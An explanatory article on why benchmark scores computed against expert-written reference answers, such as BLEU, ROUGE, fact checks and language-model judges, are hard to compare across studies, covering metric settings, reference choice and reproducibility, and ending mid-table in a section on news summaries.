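# Benchmarks with expert-written reference answers: why their scores are hard to compare across studies, and what a unified evaluation protocol would need

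## What goes into a score against a reference answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions or sums, have a single right answer that a computer can check. Many of the tasks people give to language models have no such answer, such as translating a sentence, summarizing a news article, writing up a chest X-ray, or replying to a patient. For these, benchmark makers often ask an expert to write a reference answer in advance, and then score each system by how well its output matches that answer.

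Reference answers save labour because experts write them once and researchers can reuse them for years, whereas experts grading outputs by hand would have to start again with every new system. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, found that almost all common metrics rely on such references and on the assumption that an output closer to the human text is better. Scores from different studies are hard to compare because, even when they have the same name, they may depend on different experts, rules for what counts as correct, and code.

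### One question, many good answers

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty to what it calls the "Key Problem": people can word the same idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing when two wordings mean the same thing are the language models being tested.

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count the acceptable translations of a sentence. Annotators took 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences and typed in English equivalents for each phrase ("prime minister", "premier", "head of government"), which software then combined into whole sentences. When all the annotators' work was pooled, the median sentence had more than twenty billion acceptable translations. These sets were still incomplete. When Dreyer and Marcu compared them with other people's independent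 translations, the nearest match still differed by edits amounting to 19 percent of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34 percent for Chinese. About half of the edits were minor, such as an optional "the" or "this" in place of "that".

A benchmark with one reference per item includes only one of many good answers, so good human work can score badly against it. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored human summaries of the same document against one another using ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure that runs from 0 to 100. The averages on three datasets were between about 25 and 29.

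The wording of a reference answer can also favour one system over another. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on the same text, once in English and once in Spanish translation. The models should have had equal knowledge, but their scores differed. On Natural Questions, where a model writes a short free answer, the gap disappeared once the researchers added paraphrases to the accepted answers.

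### The parts of a score

A published score is the result of a function with several arguments:

S(f) = A { M(f(xᵢ), Rᵢ; C, θ, J) : i = 1, …, n }

Here f is the system under test and f(xᵢ) is its output on item i. The other symbols stand for the evaluators' choices.

| Symbol | Part | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ … xₙ | Test items | Which questions or documents, and how many |
| Rᵢ | Reference set for item i | Who wrote the reference answers, from what information, and how many there are |
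| C | Correctness criterion | What an output must contain, and may not contain, to count as correct |
| M, θ | Matching method and metric settings | How the comparison runs, down to how a program splits words or treats capital letters |
| J | Judge | The person or language model that decides whether an output meets C (absent when a program only counts words) |
| A | Averaging | How the item scores become one number |

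Readers want to learn about f. A change in any of the other arguments can move S while f stays exactly as it was.

A score depends partly on how many reference answers each question has. *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, has at least three human answers per question in its test data, and a model's answer is scored against the one it matches best. To measure human performance, the evaluators hold out one of the human answers and compare it with the rest, so people have one fewer chance of a match than models do. *MeeQA* (2023) notes that this makes the human and model scores incomparable. Estimates of human performance also depend on the method used. *NewsQA* (2016) reports that the original estimate of human performance on SQuAD was 0.905, while the NewsQA team used a different method and got 0.807. The best published model at the time scored 0.778, which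 was 13 points below the first estimate and 3 below the second.

The averaging method also affects the score. Biderman and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Averaging over all questions gives a result several percentage points different from averaging within each subject first and then across subjects.

### Counting shared words

The simplest matching method counts the words that an output and a reference share. Precision (P) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the output, and recall (R) is the same number divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

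Suppose a system summarizes a local news story as "The council approved the budget". Two editors have each written a reference.

| Reference | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved next year's budget | 4 (the, council, approved, budget) | 4/5 | 4/6 | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 |
| Councillors passed the spending plan | 1 (the) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.20 |

The output has "the" twice, but each reference has it once, so only one counts. The output is the same in each row, and both editors describe the same event.

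Metric settings also change these scores. SQuAD's scoring rules ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and *BOS Summary* (2026) still follows them for a similar benchmark. Removing the articles changes 0.73 to 0.75 and 0.20 to 0. A study that uses both editors' references must also decide how to combine them. Under the original settings, keeping the better match gives 0.73 and taking the mean gives 0.46.

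A rival system might write "Councillors passed the budget", which scores 0.40 against "The council approved next year's budget" and 0.67 against "Councillors passed the spending plan". So which system wins depends on which editor supplies the reference. This is a ranking reversal, in which a change in the evaluation alone swaps the systems' order.

The false sentence "The council rejected next year's budget" shares five of its six words with the reference and scores 0.83, higher than the true summary's 0.73. Word overlap has no explicit criterion for correctness, so the counting formula serves as the criterion, and it gives a wrong verb the same weight as a missing article. Correct answers can also lose marks, as happened in *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering benchmark, when human testers wrote "0" where the reference had "zero".

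### Facts and grades

Fact matching breaks the reference into separate statements and checks whether the output contains each one. The reference about next year's budget contains perhaps three: the council made a decision about a budget, the decision was to approve it, and the budget was next year's. The output "The council approved the budget" covers two of the three, for a recall of 0.67. If the criterion does not require the year, the output covers both required statements, for a recall of 1. Someone has to list the statements, and someone has to decide whether "passed the spending plan" means the same as "approved the budget", so fact matching requires both a criterion and a judge.

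The remaining method is to have a person or a language model grade the output, either as a whole or against a checklist of separate, often weighted, criteria. Graders can work without a reference answer, but the results may be worse. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of inexpensive language models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Removing the grading criteria alone made no measurable difference, but then removing the official answer as well cut the graders' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised the scores. Criteria mattered more in *RAVEL* (2026), which tested a model judge on longer writing tasks. On one task, the judge's preferences matched human ones 92 percent of the time with the full grading setup, 72 percent without the criteria and 56 percent without the reference. Criteria probably matter less for exam questions because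 the official answer already contains most of what a grader needs to know, more than a reference text does for a writing task.

Word overlap is still common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that about 95 percent of the 2025 papers it examined used automatic metrics, prominently including word overlap. Language-model judges appeared in 46 percent, slightly more than human evaluation. According to Janeiro and colleagues, the field had largely converged on model judges for free-form answers by 2026. Yang and colleagues did not count fact matching separately, but several recent benchmarks in medicine and other professions use checklists, a similar method. *ExecRubrics* (2026) reviews these benchmarks, which include HealthBench, ProfBench and PRBench.

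### Equal scores and equal order

Two studies have absolute comparability if equal scores from them mean equal quality. They have rank comparability, a weaker property, if they would put the same systems in the same order. A developer choosing between two translation systems needs only the correct order. A hospital deciding whether a system's reports are good enough to use needs scores that are meaningful on their own, and often they are not. Miller (2024) observes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a model's score usually makes sense only in relation to the scores of other models.

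Whether a ranking stays the same when the experts change depends partly on how much experts differ. Inter-annotator agreement measures this difference, either as the rate at which people give the same judgment or as a figure corrected for chance. A common corrected figure is Cohen's kappa, (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If two physicians each mark 70 of 100 outputs as correct and they agree on 80 of the outputs, then e is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and kappa is about 0.52, so the 80 percent agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears. Even high agreement within one study shows only that its annotators applied the same criterion, which may differ from the criterion used in another study.

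Search engine researchers have studied the consequences for decades. In their tests, assessors mark which documents are relevant to a query, and these marks serve as the reference set. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that different assessors' marks produced very similar rankings of search systems, even though the assessors disagreed substantially about individual documents. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the test on a 2019 collection. Agreement between assessors was poor, with an overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rankings still had a Kendall's tau of 0.897 (1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order), which corresponds to about 95 percent of system pairs keeping their order. However, some systems dropped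 sharply under the new marks.

Language-model judges, too, often agree with human assessors on how systems rank but not on how high they score. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), most of the automatic judging methods ranked search systems much as human assessors did, with tau generally above 0.85, but the average grades they gave were well above or below the human average. A study that used one of the higher-grading methods would report higher scores for the same systems than a study that used human assessors.

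A change in the evaluation preserves the ranking of systems when it shifts all their scores by a similar amount, but not when it favours the habits of some systems over others. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that human judgments favoured a set of "Oracle" rankers over rankers built on language models, while language-model judges placed every model-based ranker above the Oracle rankers. Good rank correlations from search research are encouraging, but they do not justify assuming that rankings will be comparable for a new kind of system or a new judge.

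### What more test items can fix

Part of the difference between two scores is luck in the choice of items, and this part shrinks as the benchmark grows. Miller gives the standard error of an average score as the square root of Var(s)/n, where Var(s) is the variance of the item scores and n is the number of independent items. For a system that gets 70 percent of items right, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 items and 0.46 with 10,000. Related items provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so treating them as independent understates the error. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found the true standard error to be about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

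A difference in criterion, by contrast, does not shrink as the benchmark grows. One study might accept "The council approved the budget" while another rejects it for omitting the year. If the stricter rule fails an extra 10 outputs in every 100, the studies' scores will differ by about 10 points whether the benchmark has 100 items or 10,000. The larger benchmark makes that gap statistically significant, and so easier to mistake for a difference in quality.

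Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, come close to a direct test. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one, and had five language models judge the same pairs of answers, so that only the judge varied. Depending on the judge, tau with the ranking of the nine systems from human votes ranged from 0.89 to 0.17, which means the judges ordered between 2 and 15 of the 36 system pairs differently from the human votes.

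Han and Kim then asked how many verdicts a judge needed before it reliably picked the same winner as the human votes. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 system pairs with a clear human preference. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably match the human choice on 16 of the 23 pairs, even with all the available verdicts, at most 100 per pair. Some of those pairs may have been too close for 100 verdicts to settle. In others, Luna's verdicts favored the other system, so more verdicts would only confirm the disagreement. This doesn't show that Luna was wrong, because each comparison had only one vote, from an ordinary user, and no expert checked it.

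## BLEU and ROUGE: one metric name, many ways of computing it

BLEU, used for translation, and ROUGE, used for summarization, score a system's output by counting the words it shares with a human reference. This avoids disagreement between judges, but researchers have computed each metric with many different programs and settings. As a result, either score can change by several points even when the output and the reference stay the same.

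### The BLEU formula

In *Bleu*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed the metric as a cheap substitute for human ratings of machine translation. A companion paper, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), attributes part of its appeal to the fact that comparing human ratings from different sites had often been "a fool's errand", because the raters changed and the criteria were vague.

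BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. An n-gram counts no more often than it appears in any single reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". The score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter (c is the output's length and r the reference's). Most papers multiply the result by 100. In an example from the documentation of SacreBLEU, a scoring program, an English–German system has precisions of 54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 percent and a brevity penalty of 1, which gives a BLEU of 20.8.

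BLEU adds up matches over the whole test set before dividing, rather than averaging sentence scores, so one sentence can have a large effect. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) replaced the last sentence of one system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, which lowered BLEU from 25.5 to 18.7.

The details of the formula matter even more when scoring a single sentence. If the output is "The council approved the budget" and the reference is "The council approved next year's budget", the output matches 4 of 5 single words, 2 of 4 pairs, 1 of 3 triples and 0 of 2 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these fractions, so the last one makes the whole score zero. Many programs therefore apply smoothing, which replaces a zero with a small number. SacreBLEU's default smoothing changes the zero to 1/4, and after a brevity penalty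 of 0.82 the sentence scores 35.

Tokenization, the way a program splits text into words, also changes the result. If the program splits "year's" into "year" and "'s", the reference has seven tokens instead of six, the brevity penalty drops to 0.67, and the score falls to 29.

### The ROUGE formulas

Two years after BLEU, Chin-Yew Lin, in *ROUGE*, presented a set of similar measures for summaries. ROUGE-N divides by the length of the reference instead of the output, so it measures recall:

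ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the reference that the output matches) / (all n-grams in the reference)

For the council sentence, ROUGE-1 is 4/6 and ROUGE-2 is 2/5.

Lin's paper describes three ways to calculate ROUGE with several references. The main formula pools the n-grams of all references. A later passage describes scoring the output against each reference separately and keeping the best result. Lin's software leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best match among the rest, and averages the results. Leaving one out lets evaluators score a human summary under the same conditions as a machine's, which SQuAD's method did not allow. If the second editor's "Councillors passed the spending plan" is added as a second reference, ROUGE-1 for the council sentence is 0.45 by the first method, 0.67 by the second and 0.43 by the third.

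ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 because it shares three of four words in order, while "the gunman kill police" shares only two and scores 0.5. Stemming, which reduces words to a root so that "kill" and "killed" match, would raise the first sentence's score to 1 and leave the second at 0.5.

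ROUGE-L combines precision P and recall R as (1 + β²)PR/(R + β²P). The evaluation campaign for which Lin built the ROUGE package used a β so large that only recall counted. Setting β = 1, which gives the ordinary F1, later became standard, but the metric was still called ROUGE-L.

### One translation, several BLEU scores

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much such choices matter in practice. Post took the output of one system from the 2017 evaluation campaign of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and processed the output and the reference in several common ways before scoring. Two of the twelve language directions look like this:

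| Processing | German to English | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher splits words with a standard tool | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| Researcher also splits compound words | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| Official WMT script does its own splitting | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Official WMT script, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 | 32.8 |

With capital letters kept, the spread for German to English is 1.8 points, the largest Post found; the average over all directions was about 1. Post notes that differences of this size are often larger than the gains that papers claim. Readers can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because moving from the first method to the official one raises the German–English score by 1.8 and lowers the English–Russian score by 1.3.

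A mistake in a researcher's own processing can do more damage. Many older systems had a limited vocabulary and replaced rare words with a placeholder. If a researcher accidentally did the same to the reference, the placeholders would count as matches. Post simulated this for English to Finnish, and the score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Post had once made a similar mistake by processing the reference in an early version of a research workflow, which changed scores by half a point. Researchers who score chest X-ray reports face the same issue when they lowercase or truncate the radiologist's text.

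The number of references matters about as much. The same system's English–Finnish output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. Older Arabic and Chinese test sets had four references, and scores on them reached the high 40s, which made systems seem unusually good at translating these languages.

Even the name of a test set can be ambiguous. The WMT 2014 organizers removed about 10 percent of the English–German sentences after finding problems in them, leaving 2,737, and later released a corrected, complete set of 3,004. Researchers have reported results on both versions, often without stating which they used.

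Post also tried to work out which processing seven well-known papers had used, and for four of them could not tell.

### SacreBLEU and its signature

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that computes BLEU the way WMT does. A researcher names a test set, and the program downloads the source sentences and the references. The researcher runs the source through a translation system and gives the program the output as ordinary text, not yet split into tokens. The program then splits both the output and the references by its own rules, so the researcher never needs to process the references.

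Beside the score, SacreBLEU prints a signature, a short line that records the settings. The documentation for version 2 shows this one:

`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | One reference per sentence |
| case:mixed | Capital and small letters count as different |
| eff:no | All four n-gram lengths count, even one with no matches (this matters mainly for single sentences) |
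| tok:13a | The program splits words as the official WMT script does |
| smooth:exp | Exponential smoothing replaces zero counts |
| version:2.0.0 | The version of SacreBLEU |

How the text is split into words can alone account for a large difference in scores. In a Japanese example from the documentation, the score is 2.1 with the default tokenizer and 14.5 with one made for Japanese.

The signature in Post's paper also included the language pair and the test set, including which version of the 2014 set a researcher had used. The signature above includes neither, so two scores with identical signatures can come from different sentences. Researchers can also give the program their own reference file. If they lowercase that file and the output beforehand, the signature still reads "case:mixed".

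### After the tool existed

Marie and colleagues read 769 translation papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8 percent reported BLEU, and 74.3 percent reported neither another metric nor a human evaluation. Before 2015, authors rarely copied scores from earlier papers to compare with their own, but nearly 40 percent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 included copied scores.

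SacreBLEU was gaining users by then, but it was far from standard. Authors sometimes compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools, and they often left out the signature. Marie and colleagues counted a paper as using SacreBLEU if it scored at least one of its systems with the program, so fewer papers used it properly than their count suggests. In 2019 and 2020, 17.4 percent of papers combined every bad practice on their list: BLEU as the only evidence, some scores copied, no SacreBLEU, no test of statistical significance, and systems trained or tested on different data.

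Their own experiment shows how a copied score can mislead. At WMT 2020, the Japanese–English system Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 25.5 and its rival NiuTrans scored 26.6. Marie and colleagues processed Tohoku's output and the reference in common ways before scoring them with SacreBLEU. Lowercasing raised Tohoku's score to 26.9, and splitting words more aggressively while standardizing the punctuation raised it to 27.8. A researcher who compared either score with NiuTrans's 26.6, copied from a paper, would rank Tohoku above NiuTrans only because of the processing.

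Researchers who copy a score also can't test whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant, because the test requires both systems' translations and a copied score comes without them. Marie and colleagues therefore called SacreBLEU a patch and advised against comparing copied scores at all. A better solution is to publish the outputs so that others can rescore them. SacreBLEU now offers the submitted translations for some WMT test sets.

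### ROUGE had no shared program

ROUGE has an original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, but researchers have written many substitutes for it. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE and 831 code repositories linked to them. Only 20 percent of the papers gave enough detail to repeat the calculation, and 5 percent listed the parameters. Thirty-five percent named the software, and 76 percent of those citations were to packages whose scores differed from the original program's.

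Grusky compares the 20 percent with the 39 percent of psychology studies that a large project reproduced. The two figures measure different things, since the psychologists reran experiments and Grusky checked whether papers included enough information for anyone to try to reproduce their results.

Grusky tested how the missing details could affect the score of Lead-3, a very simple system that copies the first three sentences of a news article. The articles came from the CNN/Daily Mail benchmark, whose references are the highlights journalists wrote for each story. Grusky changed one setting at a time.

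| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Drop very common words such as "the" | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Set β to 1.2 instead of 1 | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Do not split the summary into sentences | no effect | no effect | −11.17 |
| *For comparison: average gap between the top five systems* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

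On Lead-3, the only system on which Grusky measured the effect, stemming alone raised ROUGE-1 by more than three times the average gap between leading systems. Grusky suspects that about half of published scores use stemming, which makes them hard to compare with the rest. For example, Grusky lists published scores of 44.16 and 44.17 for the models BART (without stemming) and PEGASUS (with it). The exact effect of stemming on BART is uncertain, but if it is close to the effect on Lead-3, BART would lead by more than a point with stemming applied to both.

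Grusky also tested 17 of the substitute packages on about 13,000 summaries, and all but one had errors. Google's package matched the original exactly on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 with stemming off, but its default ROUGE-L differed on 97 percent of summaries. A Microsoft package, popular for scoring image captions, set β to 1.2 because its programmers had apparently confused two parameters of the original. A β above 1 gives recall more weight, which tends to favour longer outputs, so the mistake could change rankings as well as scores.

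Grusky also used a faulty package with carefully chosen settings to raise Lead-3's ROUGE-1 score from its normal 40.34 to 73.89, and jokingly presented the result as a new model called Rogue-3. The best real system scored 47.78.

Naming the package is not always enough, because packages change. The package files2rouge had no stemming before October 2019, then offered it as an option, and applied it by default from August 2020. When Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) replaced Hugging Face's package with files2rouge in *CiteBench*, a benchmark for text that describes cited papers, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points. They traced the difference to stemming, with smaller effects from word splitting and the removal of common words. An earlier paper had used files2rouge, so anyone comparing its scores with theirs would have credited its models with an advantage that came from the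 software.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used. Yang and colleagues found BLEU in 81.5 percent of the translation papers they examined from 2020 to 2025. COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations, has been the second most common since 2022. In summarization, the most common metrics are ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning. Yang and colleagues recorded which metrics each paper used but not whether it reported the settings.

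*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), which tracks translation systems over several years, illustrates a good practice now available to translation researchers. It rescored the saved outputs from 2023 and 2025 alongside those from 2026 with one version of SacreBLEU, so that a change in the software could not be mistaken for progress. It also treats 30 BLEU as one of two thresholds for a usable translation, which is harder to defend. A fixed threshold requires scores to be comparable in absolute terms, and Post's results suggest that a score of 30 means different things in different languages and with different numbers of references.

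One reason to keep using BLEU is its long history of scores, which *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, calls a valuable record of progress. However, much of that record predates SacreBLEU, and readers often cannot recover the settings used to compute the scores.

Three papers from 2025 show that ROUGE-L still has no single definition in print.

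- *BioPars* (2025), on a Persian biomedical model, gives Lin's formula without a value for β.
- *Résumé abstractif à partir d'une transcription audio* (2025), on summarizing recordings, divides the common subsequence by the length of one text and says that ROUGE averages over several references, where Lin's paper takes the best.
- *DPS* (2025), on summarizing computer code, prints the formula with β where Lin has β² in the numerator.

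The last slip makes no difference when β is 1, and the *DPS* team does name the software it used, which is more useful to a reader than the formula. But that software is Google's package, whose default ROUGE-L differed from the original in Grusky's tests. Software research has a similar problem with BLEU. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey, found little detail about the calculation in the papers it covered, but recovered most of the details from the papers' released code and data.

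Scores from newer metrics also depend on their settings. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, tried to reproduce the results of four metrics built on language models and had problems with three, partly because of undocumented text processing. In another case, the original authors had compared their metric with the wrong column of a data file, which inflated its apparent agreement with human ratings by 5 points. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) addresses a bias in COMET caused by how its tokenizer handles the different scripts of Indian languages.

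Some translation developers are moving to model judges. *Hy-MT3* (2026) presents a new translation model and scores it with a judge that follows a checklist. On data from WMT's 2026 campaign, the judge's comparisons between systems agreed with human ones at 0.920 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.890 for chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters. This is a real but modest improvement for ranking systems, and it requires other researchers to reproduce the judge's model, instructions and checklist instead of a tokenizer.

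### Same code, different references

If two studies score the same test set with the same references and the same SacreBLEU settings, a difference in BLEU comes from the translations. Before 2018, readers often could not assume this. But the score still depends on the reference. Under the signature shown earlier, "The council approved the budget" scores 35 against the first editor's reference and 11 against the second's, "Councillors passed the spending plan". Choosing a different human summary of a news article can change ROUGE scores in the same way. The signature includes the number of references, but not who wrote them or what instructions the writers had.

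Shared code also doesn't change what BLEU counts as correct. With the first editor's reference and identical settings, the false sentence "The council rejected next year's budget" scores 38, three points more than the true one. In a real example, Marie and colleagues scored the two Japanese–English systems with SacreBLEU under the same settings, and NiuTrans came out ahead by a statistically significant 1.1 points. These BLEU scores could be compared directly, but WMT's human evaluation ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first, and so did chrF.

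Post modelled SacreBLEU on evalb, a program that researchers have shared for decades to compare scores across papers on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Evalb's parameter file specifies details such as whether punctuation counts. But parsing researchers also shared a standard reference set, which annotators had marked up under one scheme that defined a correct analysis. Translation and summarization have no such scheme, so two experts can follow their instructions faithfully and still write references that share hardly any words.

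## News summaries: which human summary is the reference and what judges are asked

Most summarization benchmarks have one human summary per text, such as the journalists' highlights in CNN/Daily Mail. One experiment measured how rankings change when a different human summary is used as the reference. Another kept the summaries the same and changed the question human judges answered about them.

### Changing the reference

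*References Matter* used three datasets in which several people had summarized each text.

| Dataset | Texts | Human summaries per text | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles | 11 (the original highlights and ten by crowd workers) | 16 from 2017–2019, plus 4 language models |
| GUMSum | 48 texts in 12 genres | 5 | 4 language models |
| DUC2004 | 489 news articles | 4 for most articles, each at most 75 characters long | 4 language models |

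The language models were small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, together with Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

For each text, the researchers drew one human summary at random as the reference. They scored every system against these references, ranked the systems, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They compared the 100 rankings with one another using Kendall's tau. The table shows the average tau for six metrics. METEOR counts synonyms and related word forms as matches, and BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings.

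| Metric | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

SummEval's 20 systems form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.51 means that two ROUGE-1 rankings typically ordered about 47 of those pairs differently, compared with about 13 for BLEURT. The taus in the other two columns are less precise because four systems form only six pairs, so a single swap lowers tau by 0.33.

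The researchers suspect that DUC2004's rankings were stable because its summaries are so short. It probably also helped that DUC2004 has many more texts, so random variation averages out, and that its systems are further apart. Their ROUGE-1 scores range from 37.4 to 47.7, compared with 35.9 to 37.5 for the same four models on SummEval.

Averaging helps here because each draw mixed summaries by different people. It would not help if all of a benchmark's references came from one source with its own style, as CNN/Daily Mail's do. When the researchers scored the original highlights against the ten crowd workers' summaries, all but one of the word-overlap metrics ranked the highlights below every system.

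On SummEval, the researchers also scored each human summary of an article against the others, and the best and worst were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. The systems' summaries of an article spanned less than 20 points, and the four language models' summaries far less. The comparison is loose because the 35 points are the spread among human summaries, not the change in one system's score when the reference changes. But the four language models' averages on SummEval were within 1.7 points of one another, so even a small effect from changing the reference could reorder them.

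Adding references makes rankings more stable, but how quickly depends on how the metric combines them. When ROUGE kept only the score from the best-matching reference, it needed five to ten references on SummEval to match BERTScore's stability with one. When ROUGE-L averaged its scores over the references, it was more stable than BERTScore once both metrics had more than three. The researchers advise against using ROUGE or BLEU on datasets with a single reference.

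Stable rankings don't guarantee that a metric agrees with human ratings. BLEURT had the most stable rankings on SummEval, but with one reference its scores for individual summaries matched human ratings less well than ROUGE's did. On GUMSum, where language models wrote all the outputs, every metric correlated weakly at best with human ratings, and extra references didn't help.

*Not too long do read* (2025) tested newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, on very short summaries of scientific papers and found a similar spread among human writers. Researchers' summaries of the same paper matched one another less closely than the models' summaries matched the references.

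### Breaking a reference into facts

Word overlap could be the cause, since two references may state the same facts in different words. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had people check summaries for the reference's facts instead. Their collection, RoSE, contains human scores for about 22,000 summaries by 28 systems.

The researchers divided each reference into atomic content units, short statements that each contain one fact. For each sentence, one of them wrote a unit for the main clause and another for each further detail. CNN/Daily Mail references average about 11 units. Three crowd workers then decided whether each unit was present in a system's summary. The score is the share of units present.

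One reference in RoSE describes a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Chelsea's Oscar. It has nine units, including that Chelsea got no penalty, that Oscar is Brazilian, and that Didier Drogba replaced him. A summary by BRIO, a system trained on CNN/Daily Mail, contained seven units and scored 0.77, while GPT-3's contained three and scored 0.33. GPT-3's summary also included that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty and perhaps a red card, but this did not add to its score because the journalist had left it out of the highlights.

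A long summary has more chances to include each unit, so the researchers also calculated a normalized score:

normalized score = score × e^(min(0, (1 − s/r)/α))

Here s is the length of the summary, r is the length of the reference, and α controls how severe the penalty is. α is set separately for each dataset so that the normalized score no longer rises with length. It is 2 for CNN/Daily Mail, 5 for XSum (also news) and 0.5 for SamSum (chat conversations). A summary 40 percent longer than its reference loses 18 percent of its score on CNN/Daily Mail, 8 percent on XSum and 55 percent on SamSum, so normalized scores from different datasets aren't comparable, even though the formula and its name are the same.

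### Four questions about the same summaries

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues then had crowd workers judge the same summaries for 100 of the CNN/Daily Mail articles under three other instructions. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

| Instruction | What the judge sees | What the judge decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
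| Rate without the source | The summary alone | How good it seems as a summary of some longer article, from 1 to 5 | 0.35 |
| Rate against the source | The summary and the article | How well it covers all the important points and only those, from 1 to 5 | 0.22 |
| Rate similarity | The summary and the reference | How similar their information is, whatever the wording, from 1 to 5 | 0.27 |
| Check facts | The summary, the reference and its units | Whether each unit is present | 0.75 |

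If all four instructions measured summary quality, they should rank systems in roughly the same order. The next table shows how the average scores from each instruction correlate across 12 systems, all trained on CNN/Daily Mail. It uses the normalized fact-check scores.

| | Against the source | Similarity | Fact check | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
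| Against the source | | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| Similarity | | | 0.76 | −0.55 |
| Fact check | | | | −0.30 |

The two instructions that involve a reference agree fairly well with each other, as do the two that don't, but there is almost no relation between the pairs. With only 12 systems, a correlation between about −0.58 and 0.58 could be due to chance, so the observed −0.25 doesn't show that the two criteria conflict. It does make a strong positive relation unlikely.

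The choice of instruction reversed the ranking of GPT-3, which had no special training on CNN/Daily Mail. The researchers compared it with BRIO, BART and T0, a general-purpose model, and also had judges rate the reference summaries.

| Summary by | Without the source | Against the source | Similarity | Fact check (not normalized) | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
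| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
| Journalists (the reference) | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

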